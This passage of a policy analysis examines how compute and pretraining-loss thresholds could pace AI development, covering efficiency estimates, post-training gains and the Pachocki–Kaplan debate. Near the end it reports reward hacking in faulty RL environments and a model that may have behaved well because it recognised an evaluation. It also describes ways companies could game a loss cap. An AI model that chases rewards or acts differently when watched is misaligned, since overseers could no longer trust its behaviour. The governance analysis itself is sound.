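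Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, showed that the pace estimated by this method can vary by around a factor of ten, depending on the performance level chosen. Old methods can reach an easy level with a little more compute, so better algorithms save little. To reach a difficult level, old methods may need vastly more compute, or may never get there, so the method attributes almost all the progress to algorithms. This difference compounds. If the compute needed halves every eight months, efficiency grows 2.8× a year, but if it halves ten times as fast, about every 24 days, efficiency grows roughly 33,000× a year.

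Erdil and Besiroglu avoided the arbitrary choice of a level by fitting an equation with time terms to a large set of image models, much as Ho and Besiroglu later did for language models. They estimated a halving time of nine months, with an interval of 4 to 25 months. Their approach assumes that one formula holds for every model, from the weakest to the strongest.

For a rule about steps, the relevant level is the frontier at the last gate, which is also where there is the least data. The three highest levels for which Scher drew a line had only two models each, and Scher gave those lines no weight.

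### Catching up is easier than going first

Scher's 60× and Ho's 3× differ partly because a follower has advantages the first developer lacked. The follower can train on the outputs of the model it is trying to match. It also knows that the goal is reachable, and often knows something about how the first developer reached it. As with DistilBERT, the first developer's compute usually isn't counted.

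A developer at the frontier has no leader to copy, so using 60× to convert its next run into effective compute would overstate the step, probably by a lot. But for the low thresholds in a treaty, catching up is what matters. If the worry is that a small group will reproduce an existing dangerous model, it doesn't matter whether the group invents a better method or copies another model's outputs. Scher argues for including distilled models for this reason, whereas Ho and colleagues exclude them because they want to know how compute relates to capability at the frontier. Both choices are reasonable for their purposes.

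*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes three estimates near 3× or 4× a year. One is Ho and colleagues' rate for pretraining, another is a guess by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the third comes from the falling price of using models, adjusted for cheaper hardware. Their agreement is also less impressive than it looks, because such different quantities could easily have similar values by coincidence.

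### Data in the recipe

The last large source of disagreement is whether better training text counts as a better algorithm. The capability-score method counts it, because a model family's recipe includes its data. Gundlach and colleagues held the data fixed in their experiments and left data improvements out of the 3,360× because they considered the published estimates too uncertain. Those estimates put most older web collections within about 3× of one another. In Patel and Han's experiments, described earlier, data contributed a factor of 12, so data alone could more than close the remaining 6.5× gap.

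Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that developers have been choosing data to suit the skills people value and test. Millidge suspects that Llama 2 would still beat the much newer Qwen3 at tasks nobody measures because nobody wants them, such as recalling obscure forum posts from 2008 or modelling the internet spam of different periods. On this view, the newer model is far more efficient at mathematics but may be less efficient at predicting the raw web.

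An office that keeps the reference data fixed still has to choose which text or tasks should make up the test. Measuring efficiency by loss on old web text could miss most of the improvement in dangerous skills, and using popular benchmarks would reward developers for training towards the test.

### Could an office defend one factor?

The table shows how far the central estimates diverge after two years. Its last column gives the raw compute needed two years later to match a run of 10^26 FLOP.

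| Method | Yearly gain | Gain over two years | FLOP to match 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled training runs, LSTM as reference | 2.1× | 4.4× | 2.3 × 10^25 |
| Scaling law with time terms | 3× | 9× | 1.1 × 10^25 |
| Fixed capability score | 6× | 36× | 2.8 × 10^24 |
| Fixed capability score, direct check | 10× | 100× | 10^24 |
| Catching up, median | 16× | 256× | 3.9 × 10^23 |
| Catching up, weighted average | 60× | 3,600× | 2.8 × 10^22 |

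At 3× a year, the 16 H100s that the draft treaty leaves unmonitored would need about 22 years to match the old run. At 60× a year, they would need about 20 days. An inspector could safely ignore such a cluster at the lower rate but would urgently need to find it at the higher one.

The next frontier run and the smallest run worth watching need different efficiency factors. For the frontier, 10× a year is easier to defend than 3×, because the 3× estimate stops in 2023 and leaves out post-training. For small runs, Scher's 20× is the more cautious assumption, and Shah's forecast wasn't far below it. These are judgements about which way to err, and they would need frequent revision. Too high a factor mainly delays developers. If an office wants effective compute to grow 4× a year and assumes a factor of 10× when the true one is 3×, developers get a step of only 1.2×. If it assumes 3× when the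 true factor is 10×, they get about 13×, as the first section showed.

Even a well-chosen yearly factor would be wrong for many individual developers, because it would be the same for all of them. GPT-5 and Grok 4 came out a month apart with a fivefold difference in compute, which is about a year and a half of progress at 3× a year.

The alternative is to measure A for each developer by training its current recipe and a fixed reference recipe at several sizes and comparing the curves. The LSTM experiments suggest that the extrapolation should be short. An error in the slope that changes the answer 7- to 11-fold in an extrapolation from 10^16 to 10^22 FLOP changes it by only about 1.4× or 1.5× over a single factor of ten. For a limit of 10^26 FLOP, a tenfold extrapolation would require reference runs of around 10^25 FLOP, costing roughly ten million dollars each at 2025 prices. Frontier developers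 could afford this, but inspectors would have to see the recipe. An office could therefore defend one official factor as a cautious default for developers that refuse such a test, but not as a measurement of every developer's efficiency.

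## Post-training and inference gains that the FLOP count misses

The test just described compares pretraining recipes, so it shows little about later improvements to a model, which developers can often make cheaply. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) surveyed such improvements in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* and converted the gains into a common unit. The survey covered fine-tuning and methods that don't change the model's parameters, such as better prompts and software that lets a model work as an agent.

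### How a compute-equivalent gain works

The unit is the *compute-equivalent gain*. Suppose a model with training compute C scores p on a test, and an enhancement raises its score to q. Let C′ be the training compute that a model without the enhancement would need to score q. Then

compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C

A gain of 5 means the enhancement improved performance as much as using five times the training compute would have. Like the efficiency factor A, the figure holds only for a particular test, scale and family of models.

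Toolformer makes a good worked example. Its developers took GPT-J, a model with about 6 billion parameters that had cost 1.5 × 10^22 FLOP to train, and fine-tuned it to use a calculator, a calendar, a search engine and other tools. They used about 2.6 × 10^8 tokens, so by the 6 × N × D approximation the fine-tuning took

6 × (6 × 10^9) × (2.6 × 10^8) ≈ 10^19 FLOP

or less than a thousandth of the original training. Toolformer then beat GPT-3, which had taken 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP, at factual knowledge, mathematics and questions about dates. The gain on those tests is therefore more than 3.1 × 10^23 / 1.5 × 10^22, or about 20. (GPT-3 also differs from GPT-J in other ways, so the tools may not deserve all the credit.)

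Most of the enhancements in the survey had a gain above 5, and many were above 20. Fine-tuning typically used less than 1 per cent of the original training compute, and sometimes less than 0.01 per cent. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own and had little confidence in any single figure. They also warned that researchers tend to report the tests on which their method does best. The gain from chain-of-thought prompting, which asks a model to reason step by step, shrank when Davidson and colleagues recalculated it with data from newer models.

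### One enhancement, many multipliers

The gain from the same enhancement can vary enormously between tasks.

| Enhancement | Large gain | Small gain |
|---|---|---|
| Toolformer | More than 20× on facts, mathematics and dates | None on translation |
| Fine-tuning on carefully cleaned scientific text | 1,700× on a hard mathematics test | 5× on an easier one |
| Training to follow instructions (InstructGPT) | More than 3,900× on following instructions | None on many language tests |

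Part of the explanation is that a calculator helps with arithmetic and not much else, but the conversion into compute also exaggerates some gains. In one study, researchers trained a checking model to judge every step of a mathematical solution instead of only the final answer, which raised the score by 8 percentage points. Using about 200 times as much pretraining compute had raised it by 20 points. If scores rise linearly with the logarithm of compute, the 8-point gain is equivalent to 200^(8/20), or about 8×, the pretraining compute. On a test where 200 times the compute added only 5 points, the same 8 points would convert to 200^(8/5), or about 4,800×. A huge multiplier may therefore mainly reflect how little extra pretraining helps with the task. If no amount of pretraining would let the plain model do the task at all, the gain can't be meaningfully converted into compute.

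Suppose an office gave Toolformer a single multiplier by taking the geometric mean of its gains, 20 for mathematics and 1 for translation. The result, 4.5, is roughly one 4× escalation step, but the model would have advanced more than two such steps in mathematics and none in translation. If the dangerous skill is the one that benefits, the average understates its gain. The office also can't multiply the gains of several enhancements together, because Davidson and colleagues suspect that each new one adds less when they all serve the same task.

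### What reinforcement learning changed

In 2023, post-training used so little compute that it could be left out of the FLOP count. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, written with members of Google DeepMind's policy staff, puts pretraining at 90 to 99 per cent of training compute when the EU drafted its AI Act. Developers then began large-scale reinforcement learning on problems that require long reasoning. This training raised the score of DeepSeek's R1-Zero on AIME, a mathematics competition, from 10 to 71 per cent. It used a fifth as much compute as pretraining the base model, so it counts as a step of 1.2× in raw FLOP.

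Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimates the compute-equivalent gain from reasoning models as how much more pretraining GPT-4o would have needed to match o1, an early reasoning model. It finds a gain on the order of 10× on three tests of mathematics and science. Reasoning models do especially well in these subjects, so 10× is probably too high for a task like writing.

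Reinforcement learning has since come to use a lot of compute. Digital Applied's *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026), a consultancy's blog post, reports that the coding company Cursor disclosed using more compute for reinforcement learning on its Composer 1.5 model than was used to pretrain the base model. In experiments with small models, *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) found that the best share of compute to use for reinforcement learning rose from about 20 per cent at 50 million parameters to about 28 per cent at 680 million. Frontier models are far larger, so this is only weak evidence about them, but it is consistent with Cursor's disclosure. The 2023 finding that post-training takes almost no compute is out of date for frontier developers, though it still holds for many smaller enhancements.

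### Adding reinforcement learning to the total

A raw count can include reinforcement learning, and SB 53 requires it to. This compute is harder to estimate than pretraining compute because much of it goes to generating answers, which uses chips less efficiently. An estimate from chips and hours therefore depends heavily on the assumed utilisation. In its cost estimates, Epoch AI assumes utilisation of 5 to 20 per cent for reinforcement learning, against 15 to 35 per cent for pretraining. An inspector who knew only the number of chips and the hours could be off by a factor of four on the reinforcement learning compute.

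Developers also have to decide which models to count. *Thomson* (2026), a technical report on a legal model from Thomson Reuters, gives a rare public breakdown of training compute. Reinforcement learning used 44 per cent of the 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP, including the compute to run separate models that graded the answers. But Thomson started from Alibaba's Qwen3.5, and the breakdown leaves out Qwen3.5's training. The European Commission (2025) says developers should include such training when they build on existing parameters. Qwen3.5 uses 17 billion parameters per token. If we assume Alibaba trained it on 30 trillion tokens, including that training adds about 3 × 10^24 FLOP and reduces the share of reinforcement learning to 6 per cent.

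Even a correct sum treats every FLOP as equally valuable. An office might give more weight to reinforcement learning, but the right weight probably changes with scale. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* discusses the philosopher Toby Ord's argument that it takes roughly 10,000 times more reinforcement learning to match the gain from 100 times more inference. Epoch AI replies that the data behind this are limited. If Ord is even roughly right, R1-Zero's gains, which took little compute, came from the start of a curve that soon flattens. An efficiency factor measured by testing the finished model avoids the choice of weights, though it still depends on the tests.

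### Synthetic data

Developers increasingly train models on text that other models wrote. A FLOP count of the final training run includes the compute used to train on this text but not the compute used to generate it. For Microsoft's phi-4, Epoch AI estimates the compute used for generation at about 25 per cent of the pretraining compute budget, which it calls an extreme case.

Counting only training compute can miss much more when a developer discards most of the synthetic data it generates. The Commission would count all the compute used to generate private synthetic data, so a developer that generates 100 samples and keeps the best 10 would count all 100. Generating a token takes about 2 FLOP per parameter, and training on it takes about 6. If the model that generates the data and the model trained on it are the same size, generation takes 100 × 2 = 200 units of compute and training takes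 10 × 6 = 60, so counting only training would miss more than three quarters of the total. The Commission exempts synthetic data that anyone can download, since developers may be unable to tell it from other public text. A developer could exploit this exemption by publishing its data first, but then its competitors could use it too.

The efficiency factor A already includes the benefit of better data, whoever wrote them. If the office calculates effective compute E from measured performance, including the compute used to generate the data in raw compute C lowers A by the same factor that it raises C, so E doesn't change. The office makes an error when it multiplies an A measured under one counting rule by a C counted under another.

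### Learning from a stronger model

Distillation uses compute to train the teacher, to run it to produce outputs, and to train the student. Epoch AI says that current policies typically count only the student's training. Orca, a model with 13 billion parameters, shows how much this can miss. Fine-tuning it on detailed answers from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 took about 2.5 per cent as much compute as its pretraining. It then roughly matched ChatGPT on a broad range of tasks, a gain that Davidson and colleagues estimate at about 10×.

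The Commission explicitly leaves out the teacher's training compute. This is partly reasonable because one teacher can have hundreds of students, and adding its full training compute to each student's total would make a tiny model look like a frontier run. The first version of New York's RAISE Act covered some distilled models directly, and that approach suits a restart better. An inspector would ask which model the student learned from and apply the teacher's safeguards to any student that comes close to it in capability. An efficiency factor can reflect the student's performance but can't account for the teacher's FLOP, as with DistilBERT.

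### Training the same base again

A developer can also post-train one base model repeatedly between two gates. According to SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science*, OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on GPT-4o's base model. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* notes that GPT-5 took fewer raw FLOP to train than GPT-4.5, because OpenAI concentrated on post-training a smaller model.

Suppose the limit is 10^26 FLOP and a developer has trained a base model with 8 × 10^25 FLOP. It adds 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP of reinforcement learning, for a total of 9.5 × 10^25. Six months later it has better training problems. If it trains the improved model for another 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, the cumulative total reaches 1.1 × 10^26 and exceeds the limit. If it applies the new training to the original base model instead, the total stays at 9.5 × 10^25. It can repeat this whenever its methods improve.

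Several existing proposals would allow this. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, advises developers in its *Issue Brief* to leave discarded versions out of the count and report only the best variant of each base model in a fixed period, such as six months. According to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, California's vetoed Senate Bill 1047 would have treated a fine-tuned version as a separate model only above 3 × 10^25 FLOP. The European Commission's *General FAQ* sets the threshold for companies that modify someone else's model at a third of the original training compute, which here would be 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP. The draft treaty's cap of 10^23 FLOP on post-training would stop the developer, but it would also stop most serious reinforcement learning.

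A step rule could instead give each base model a single post-training compute budget until the next gate and count every branch against it, including discarded ones. The budget would have to be small, given how much R1-Zero gained from post-training with a fifth of its base model's compute. It would still miss gains from better methods, so evaluators would need to test each new variant against the last one they approved.

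### More compute for each answer

AlphaCode, a programming model from 2022, generates many solutions to a problem, runs them against example tests and submits a few of the survivors. A version with 300 million parameters and a million attempts beat a version with 9 billion parameters and a thousand attempts. The larger version had taken about 100 times as much compute to train. A thousandfold increase in inference thus substituted for a hundredfold increase in training, and the training count stayed the same. (This worked partly because a computer can check code automatically. For tasks without such a check, picking out the right answer is much harder.)

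Inference compute affects capability through the amount used on each task. Adding it up across all of a model's users wouldn't help much, because a popular model can use far more compute on easy questions than its training took. An efficiency factor could include the effect only for a stated amount of compute per task. AlphaCode's factor, for example, is much larger at a million attempts than at a thousand.

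Davidson and colleagues recommend that evaluators test models with the best enhancements available, treat the results as a lower bound on capability, and leave a safety buffer for methods not yet discovered. They do not propose a rule for counting the gains from these enhancements. Evaluators at a gate would therefore test with at least as much inference compute as a determined user could afford.

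### Triggers besides pretraining scale

Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, argues that laws based on pretraining scale stop working as intended once progress comes from other sources. Caputo says regulators should then also monitor data, inference compute and new algorithms. If too many companies reach the frontier for regulators to watch each one, regulators could follow the main research methods and assess similar models as a group.

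Caputo wrote when several companies were reportedly disappointed with their latest pretraining runs, and expected that progress in pretraining might be stalling. That forecast now looks wrong, since METR's study found OpenAI's pretraining loss falling much faster in 2026. The case for other triggers still holds, because reinforcement learning and inference also kept adding capability.

Defenders of compute thresholds accept most of this but argue, as Heim and Koessler do, that training compute is only a first filter. Epoch AI adds that the most capable models will probably keep coming from the developers that spend the most. This is a convincing case for using training compute to choose whom to examine first, but it doesn't justify letting a developer skip a gate because its FLOP total barely rose.

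The extra triggers would be harder to enforce than the filter. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) finds that the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom have no independent technical way to check the compute figures that developers report, or to detect whether someone has used distillation or fine-tuning to get around a threshold.

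## Pretraining loss as the unit

A rule could limit how well a pretrained network predicts text, measured by its pretraining loss, instead of how many FLOP its training uses. On November 22, 2026, Pachocki published OpenAI's pretraining losses since GPT-3.5 and proposed common limits on loss, each tied to a milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. On December 4, Kaplan responded with Anthropic's losses and three reasons not to base a limit on loss alone.

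Pachocki argues that most of developers' techniques only harness an intelligence that comes from one simpler process, training a network to predict a huge body of text. He also calls this process compression, because a program that predicts text well can store it in a smaller file by giving likely words short codes. 机器之心 lists more practical reasons to use loss as the unit. Loss puts broad ability into one number and doesn't reach a ceiling as quickly as benchmarks do. It can give warning of abilities that nobody has thought to test, and developers can measure it before reinforcement learning begins.

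### OpenAI's figures

The approximate figures for GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and the mathematics results come from *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026), and those for the two newest models come from 机器之心.

| Model or level | Loss | What Pachocki connects with it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | – |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| A later model | about 0.76 | Groundbreaking results in mathematics |
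| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | – |
| Unreleased model, November 2026 | 0.732 | – |
| Not yet reached | 0.68 to 0.70 | Further "transformative capabilities" |

The differences in loss look small. If these are natural logarithms, GPT-3.5's average uncertainty was equivalent to choosing among 2.7 equally likely tokens, and that of the model at 0.76 was equivalent to choosing among 2.1. Because much of any text is easy to predict, the average loss falls only slightly even when a model gets much better at the hard parts.

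Pachocki matched these levels to abilities after the fact. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of AI development, as saying that nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. His warning applies to the last row of the table, since nobody can say which abilities a limit at 0.70 would keep a company from reaching.

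The proposal is also only an outline. Abu-Fadel (2026) notes in *OpenAI chief scientist proposes perplexity as a way to limit AI development* that Pachocki names no threshold or monitoring milestone and does not explain who would check compliance.

Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, took up the idea in an essay on November 30. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, they want companies to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would change over time, and a company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. They suggest using Pachocki's measure to define the limits. They also say they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control. But the loss scale doesn't show where human ability falls, so companies would need other tests to decide where to set the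 limits.

### Why better methods need no conversion factor

In the scaling law from the first section, loss depends on raw compute C for one fixed method. Allowing the method to improve, with an efficiency factor A measured by loss on the same text, gives

L = L∞ + k × (A × C)^(−α)

A developer can lower L by raising C, A, or both. A new method that triples A lowers the loss exactly as much as tripling the FLOP would. A limit on L therefore limits effective compute, A × C, and no office has to estimate A separately. If researchers spend a two-year halt improving their methods, the first run afterward reaches the old limit with fewer FLOP but still has to stop there.

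Kaplan accepts this advantage. According to 机器之心, he thinks algorithmic progress has contributed so much in recent years that loss reflects a model's ability far better than total training compute does. This is consistent with Anthropic's disclosure that most of its 2026 models used less than 10^26 FLOP. A METR employee who posts as Tenobrus, speaking personally, also calls loss a much better basis for pacing than compute alone.

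Loss is also easier to predict than Heim and Koessler's rating suggests, since developers routinely forecast it from small runs. *GPT 4.5*, a page of notes on a discussion among OpenAI staff, quotes one of them calling this predictability a defining feature of the GPT series. A developer can also measure loss during a run and stop at the limit, and an inspector could require them to do so.

Spacing the limits still raises the conversion problem, though in a milder form, because the effective compute between two losses depends on the floor L∞. The table below uses α = 0.1, as before, and three invented floors.

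| Floor L∞ | Loss after a 4× step from 0.76 | Effective compute needed to go from 0.76 to 0.70 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.66 | 2.3× |
| 0.4 | 0.71 | 6.2× |
| 0.6 | 0.74 | 110× |

So the step from 0.76 to 0.70 could be smaller than one 4× step or larger than three. Companies can estimate the floor from their own training runs, and would know much better than any outside office how large a step they were requesting.

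### Private test text and different tokenizers

A loss figure is meaningful only for a particular text. If that text was in the training data, the loss may be low only because the model memorised it. Companies therefore test on text they're sure was never public. OpenAI uses its internal code, which a staff member quoted in *GPT 4.5* describes as still the best test set they have. Anthropic also uses its own code, according to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news report on Kaplan's reply.

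The company can trust such a test because it is secret, but the secrecy also makes it hard for anyone else to repeat. OpenAI admits that its test set is small. Toby Ord suspects that the shape of OpenAI's curve may be an artefact of the measurement. Don't Worry About the Vase doubts this but doesn't rule it out.

Average loss per token also depends on the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, and companies design their own. Suppose a model's losses over a file of 1,000 characters add up to 300. If the tokenizer cuts the file into 250 tokens, the average is 1.2 per token. If another tokenizer cuts it into 200 longer tokens and the total stays at 300, the average is 1.5, although the prediction is just as good. Dividing the total by the number of characters instead gives 0.3 both times.

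OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and its published curve may not correct for that. If the new tokenizer split OpenAI's code into 10 per cent fewer tokens (an invented figure), GPT-4's loss of 0.91 would become 1.01 on the new scale. The drop to GPT-4o's 0.904, which looks trivial, would then be about a tenth. The change could have made OpenAI's progress in 2024 look slower than it was, but it can't explain anything that happened in 2026.

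Anthropic and OpenAI measure loss on different code with different software, so their values can't be compared directly. Claude 1, from March 2023, has a loss of 0.313, while OpenAI's strongest unreleased model in November 2026 has 0.732, which on a shared scale would put the 2023 chatbot far ahead. oaoage reports that only the slopes of the two curves are comparable. Even the slopes are not fully comparable, because a change of tokenizer that multiplies every loss by 1.1 also multiplies the slope by 1.1. The timing of any bend can still be compared, as can how much steeper each company's curve has become relative to its own past.

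"Common limits" would therefore need a common test text and loss measured per character. Otherwise companies could share only a relative rule, such as a maximum fall in loss since the last model that evaluators approved. Don't Worry About the Vase calls it acceptable to begin with figures that can't be compared between companies, because the trend within one family of models matters most at first. Such figures are enough for watching a trend, but a binding limit based on them would let each company choose its own starting point, test text and tokenizer.

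Measuring every model's loss on the same text would still not make the losses fully comparable. Patel and Han refused to compare their models by loss on one fixed dataset because the models had learned from different data. A model trained on text that resembles the test text will predict it better, whatever its other abilities. Loss therefore reflects an improvement in training data only to the extent that the new data help the model predict that particular test text.

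### Same loss, different ability

Kaplan's main objection is that pretraining loss takes no account of reinforcement learning. He compares loss with AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which turns results on many benchmarks into one score. 机器之心 reports these figures:

| Model | Loss, on its developer's scale | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
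| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scores 12 points higher. o1 has the same loss as GPT-4o, as expected given that OpenAI built it on GPT-4o's base model. Letting a model reason first doesn't lower its loss either, as Pachocki says. The test scores the model's prediction of each next token as it comes, so the loss doesn't reflect what the model could work out in a thousand tokens of reasoning.

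Don't Worry About the Vase reads OpenAI's curve as showing little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. On that reading, nearly all of OpenAI's progress in the period came from post-training and the move to reasoning models, apart from the larger GPT-4.5. A cap of 0.90 in force since 2023 would not have delayed o3.

A defender of Pachocki could answer that reinforcement learning builds on a base model, so a cap on the base model may limit how much reinforcement learning can achieve. The question is then how fast models can improve once their base models stop improving.

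### Progress at a fixed loss

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, published on November 30, tried to measure this. Open-weight models are useful here because anyone can download them and compute their loss on any text. Ivanov took 19 open-weight reasoning models with a published ECI score and an available base model. They came out between January 2025 and July 2026 and ranged from 8 billion to a trillion parameters. Ivanov then fitted an equation of this form:

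ECI = a + b × (loss of the base model) + c × (release date)

The coefficient c is the yearly rise in score among models whose base models predict text equally well. The estimate was 6.9 points a year (95 per cent interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best open-weight reasoning models overall improved by 13.3 points a year. The first rate is 52 per cent of the second (interval 35 to 75 per cent).

If that carries over to the leading companies, a cap on loss could at most roughly halve the speed of progress. After two years under an unchanged cap, models would still have gained about 14 points, nearly the difference between GPT-4o and o1 on Anthropic's version of the index. Ivanov doesn't think this rules out the proposal, since half speed may be better than full speed and might even be about right.

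The study avoids several weaknesses of the companies' own figures. Ivanov corrected for differences between tokenizers and used only text that appeared after the models' training data ended. Three mixtures of web pages, code and other text gave much the same result, although individual datasets didn't always agree so well. This bears on another of Ord's criticisms, that OpenAI measures loss on code while recent models have trained more heavily on code. The choice of text seems to matter little for the overall trend, at least among open-weight models.

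Ivanov is openly unsure whether the 52 per cent would hold under an actual cap. Companies that could no longer improve their base models would put more money into post-training, which should raise the figure. But post-training might also stop producing gains on a base that never improves. The date term also picks up everything that changed over those 18 months, including any distillation from stronger closed models. If a cap slowed the closed models too, developers who distil from them would have less to copy. Nineteen models are too few to separate these effects. The result is good evidence that a loss cap leaves a large part of progress untouched, but rather weak evidence for any exact share.

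### The bend of 2026

OpenAI's loss curve bends sharply downwards in 2026. Cotra and Denain of METR, with their colleague Tom Cunningham, fitted two straight lines to the 13 released models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. The ratio depends on the fit, and Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish summary of METR's work, gives a range of roughly 4 to 10 times.

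Starting from a loss of 0.732, OpenAI would reach 0.70 in about two and a half months at the new pace, and in about a year and a half at the old one. If the new pace holds, anyone hoping to agree on a limit before 0.70 has only those two and a half months to do it.

Yet neither capability score, ECI or METR's own MCI, shows a matching break in early 2026. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) places the acceleration earlier, in 2024, when reasoning models arrived. Progress sped up on three of its four measures, and reasoning models have since improved two to three times as fast as other models. OpenAI's loss was nearly flat for most of that time.

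Gates spaced evenly by loss would therefore have come at odd moments. If evaluators had to approve every 0.03 fall in loss below GPT-4's 0.91, GPT-4.5 would have crossed one gate, at 0.88, and o1 and o3 would have crossed none. OpenAI would then have crossed three more, at 0.85, 0.82 and 0.79, during a few months of 2026 in which the capability indices kept rising at their usual pace.

METR researchers Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich offered an explanation in a research note on December 5. They suggest that models differ in how well they predict a single token, which loss measures, and in how well they use a long series of tokens to work something out. Benchmarks usually let a model write as much as it needs, so progress in either ability raises the score. The balance between the two has varied over time in OpenAI's models. If the gains of 2024 and 2025 came mainly from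 better use of many tokens, and those of 2026 came more from better prediction, the indices could rise steadily while loss stayed flat and then dropped.

Techkoll stresses that this is a hypothesis, published in a format that METR reviews less thoroughly than its reports. It does fit Epoch AI's finding that WeirdML was the only measure that showed no acceleration. WeirdML gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers hadn't aimed their reinforcement learning at this kind of test, but cautions that it has only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models.

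In a comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the commentator nostalgebraist observes that OpenAI's scores on the indices began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. These may be the dates when each company began large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning. If so, a bend in a company's index scores shows when it changed its training method, and a bend in loss shows when it changed its pretraining.

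### Acceleration or catching up?

METR's graph alarmed people because it showed a sudden acceleration, which one would expect if AI systems had begun to speed up AI research. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, thinks a more mundane explanation should be the default. OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for about two years. Brockman described Spud, a model from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Once OpenAI had solved its pretraining problems, it could apply those improvements together and use computing power it had not yet been able to exploit. Outsiders usually estimate that a large run takes three to four months, so there was enough time for another in the five or six months between Spud and GPT-6.2.

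Anthropic's curve offers a partial check, since no one has reported a similar two-year failure there. METR finds that Anthropic's loss also appears to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly, partly because it had kept falling before. By the figures in 机器之心, loss fell by about 0.018 a year from Claude 1 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then by about 0.025 a year to Mythos Preview in April 2026. It then fell by about 0.043 a year, 2.4 times the earliest rate, to reach 0.225 with Anthropic's unreleased November model. But comparing a released model with an unreleased one exaggerates the slope, because companies often finish a model well before they release it.

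gw's reading therefore remains fairly plausible, although gw holds it tentatively and a few models are too small a sample to rule out some contribution from AI-assisted research. Even this mundane explanation offers little reassurance about restarting training after a halt, because improvements would accumulate during the halt in much the same way. A limit based on loss would at least reflect those improvements when they arrived.

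### How to look worse on paper

A cap reverses the usual incentive, because a company now gains from a higher loss. Kaplan points out that a higher loss does the company almost no harm. Its customers and staff care about the finished product, not pretraining loss. To score worse on a capability index, however, a company has to make a worse product or lie about its results, and auditors have a better chance of catching a lie.

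机器之心 lists several of his examples, which are much subtler than the model that never writes the letter Z. Ivanov notes that such a model has infinite perplexity, since it gives zero probability to text that does occur. Developers normally make smaller and smaller adjustments towards the end of pretraining, which lowers the loss. A company could change that schedule so that its base model looks unfinished when its loss is measured. It could also add training goals besides next-token prediction, or leave the test text in a format unlike the model's training data. Or it could switch to text diffusion, which refines many words at once and has no directly comparable loss.

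None of these necessarily weakens the model after reinforcement learning, and each could have a legitimate engineering reason. An inspector who found an unusual schedule could not tell from the schedule alone whether the company had chosen it to evade the cap. Pachocki's scheme is voluntary, and the problem may be tolerable among companies that all want the scheme to work. It becomes serious when a limit determines whether a competitor or a rival state may continue training.

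### Would a cap push companies towards riskier training?

Kaplan also worries that companies could put the effort freed by a cap into very intense reinforcement learning on a small base model. They could even move ordinary next-token prediction into the reinforcement learning stage, where a pretraining limit no longer applies. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) highlights another of Kaplan's concerns, that companies could use the waiting time to find better ways to train. Those improvements would at least show up in the loss later, unlike the reinforcement learning.

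Kaplan thinks the move to reinforcement learning could be dangerous in itself. Anthropic runs thousands of reinforcement learning environments, simulated tasks where a model earns rewards. If one of them gives out rewards incorrectly, the model can learn to chase the score instead of doing the task, and intense training amplifies the habit. He connects some recently reported alignment failures with faulty environments. Pretraining has a much simpler goal, and in Anthropic's experience a model with a stronger base generalises better from its alignment training.

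To support this, Kaplan published scores from an automated audit of four models that went through post-training together. Lower scores mean less misaligned behaviour.

| Model, from weakest to strongest base | Misalignment score |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 3.19 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 3.10 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.79 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 2.67 |

Kaplan's argument predicts this order, but he calls the evidence preliminary. Fable 5.2 also scored highest for awareness of being evaluated, so it may have behaved well partly because it recognised the test. According to oaoage, Kaplan describes the evidence as circumstantial and says no reliable science of alignment exists yet.

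The table makes Kaplan's worry plausible but doesn't test it, because the four models differ in the strength of their bases, while the danger he describes comes from more reinforcement learning on a weak base. To test that, Anthropic would have to train one base model with increasing amounts of reinforcement learning, ideally in environments of the same quality, and audit each version.

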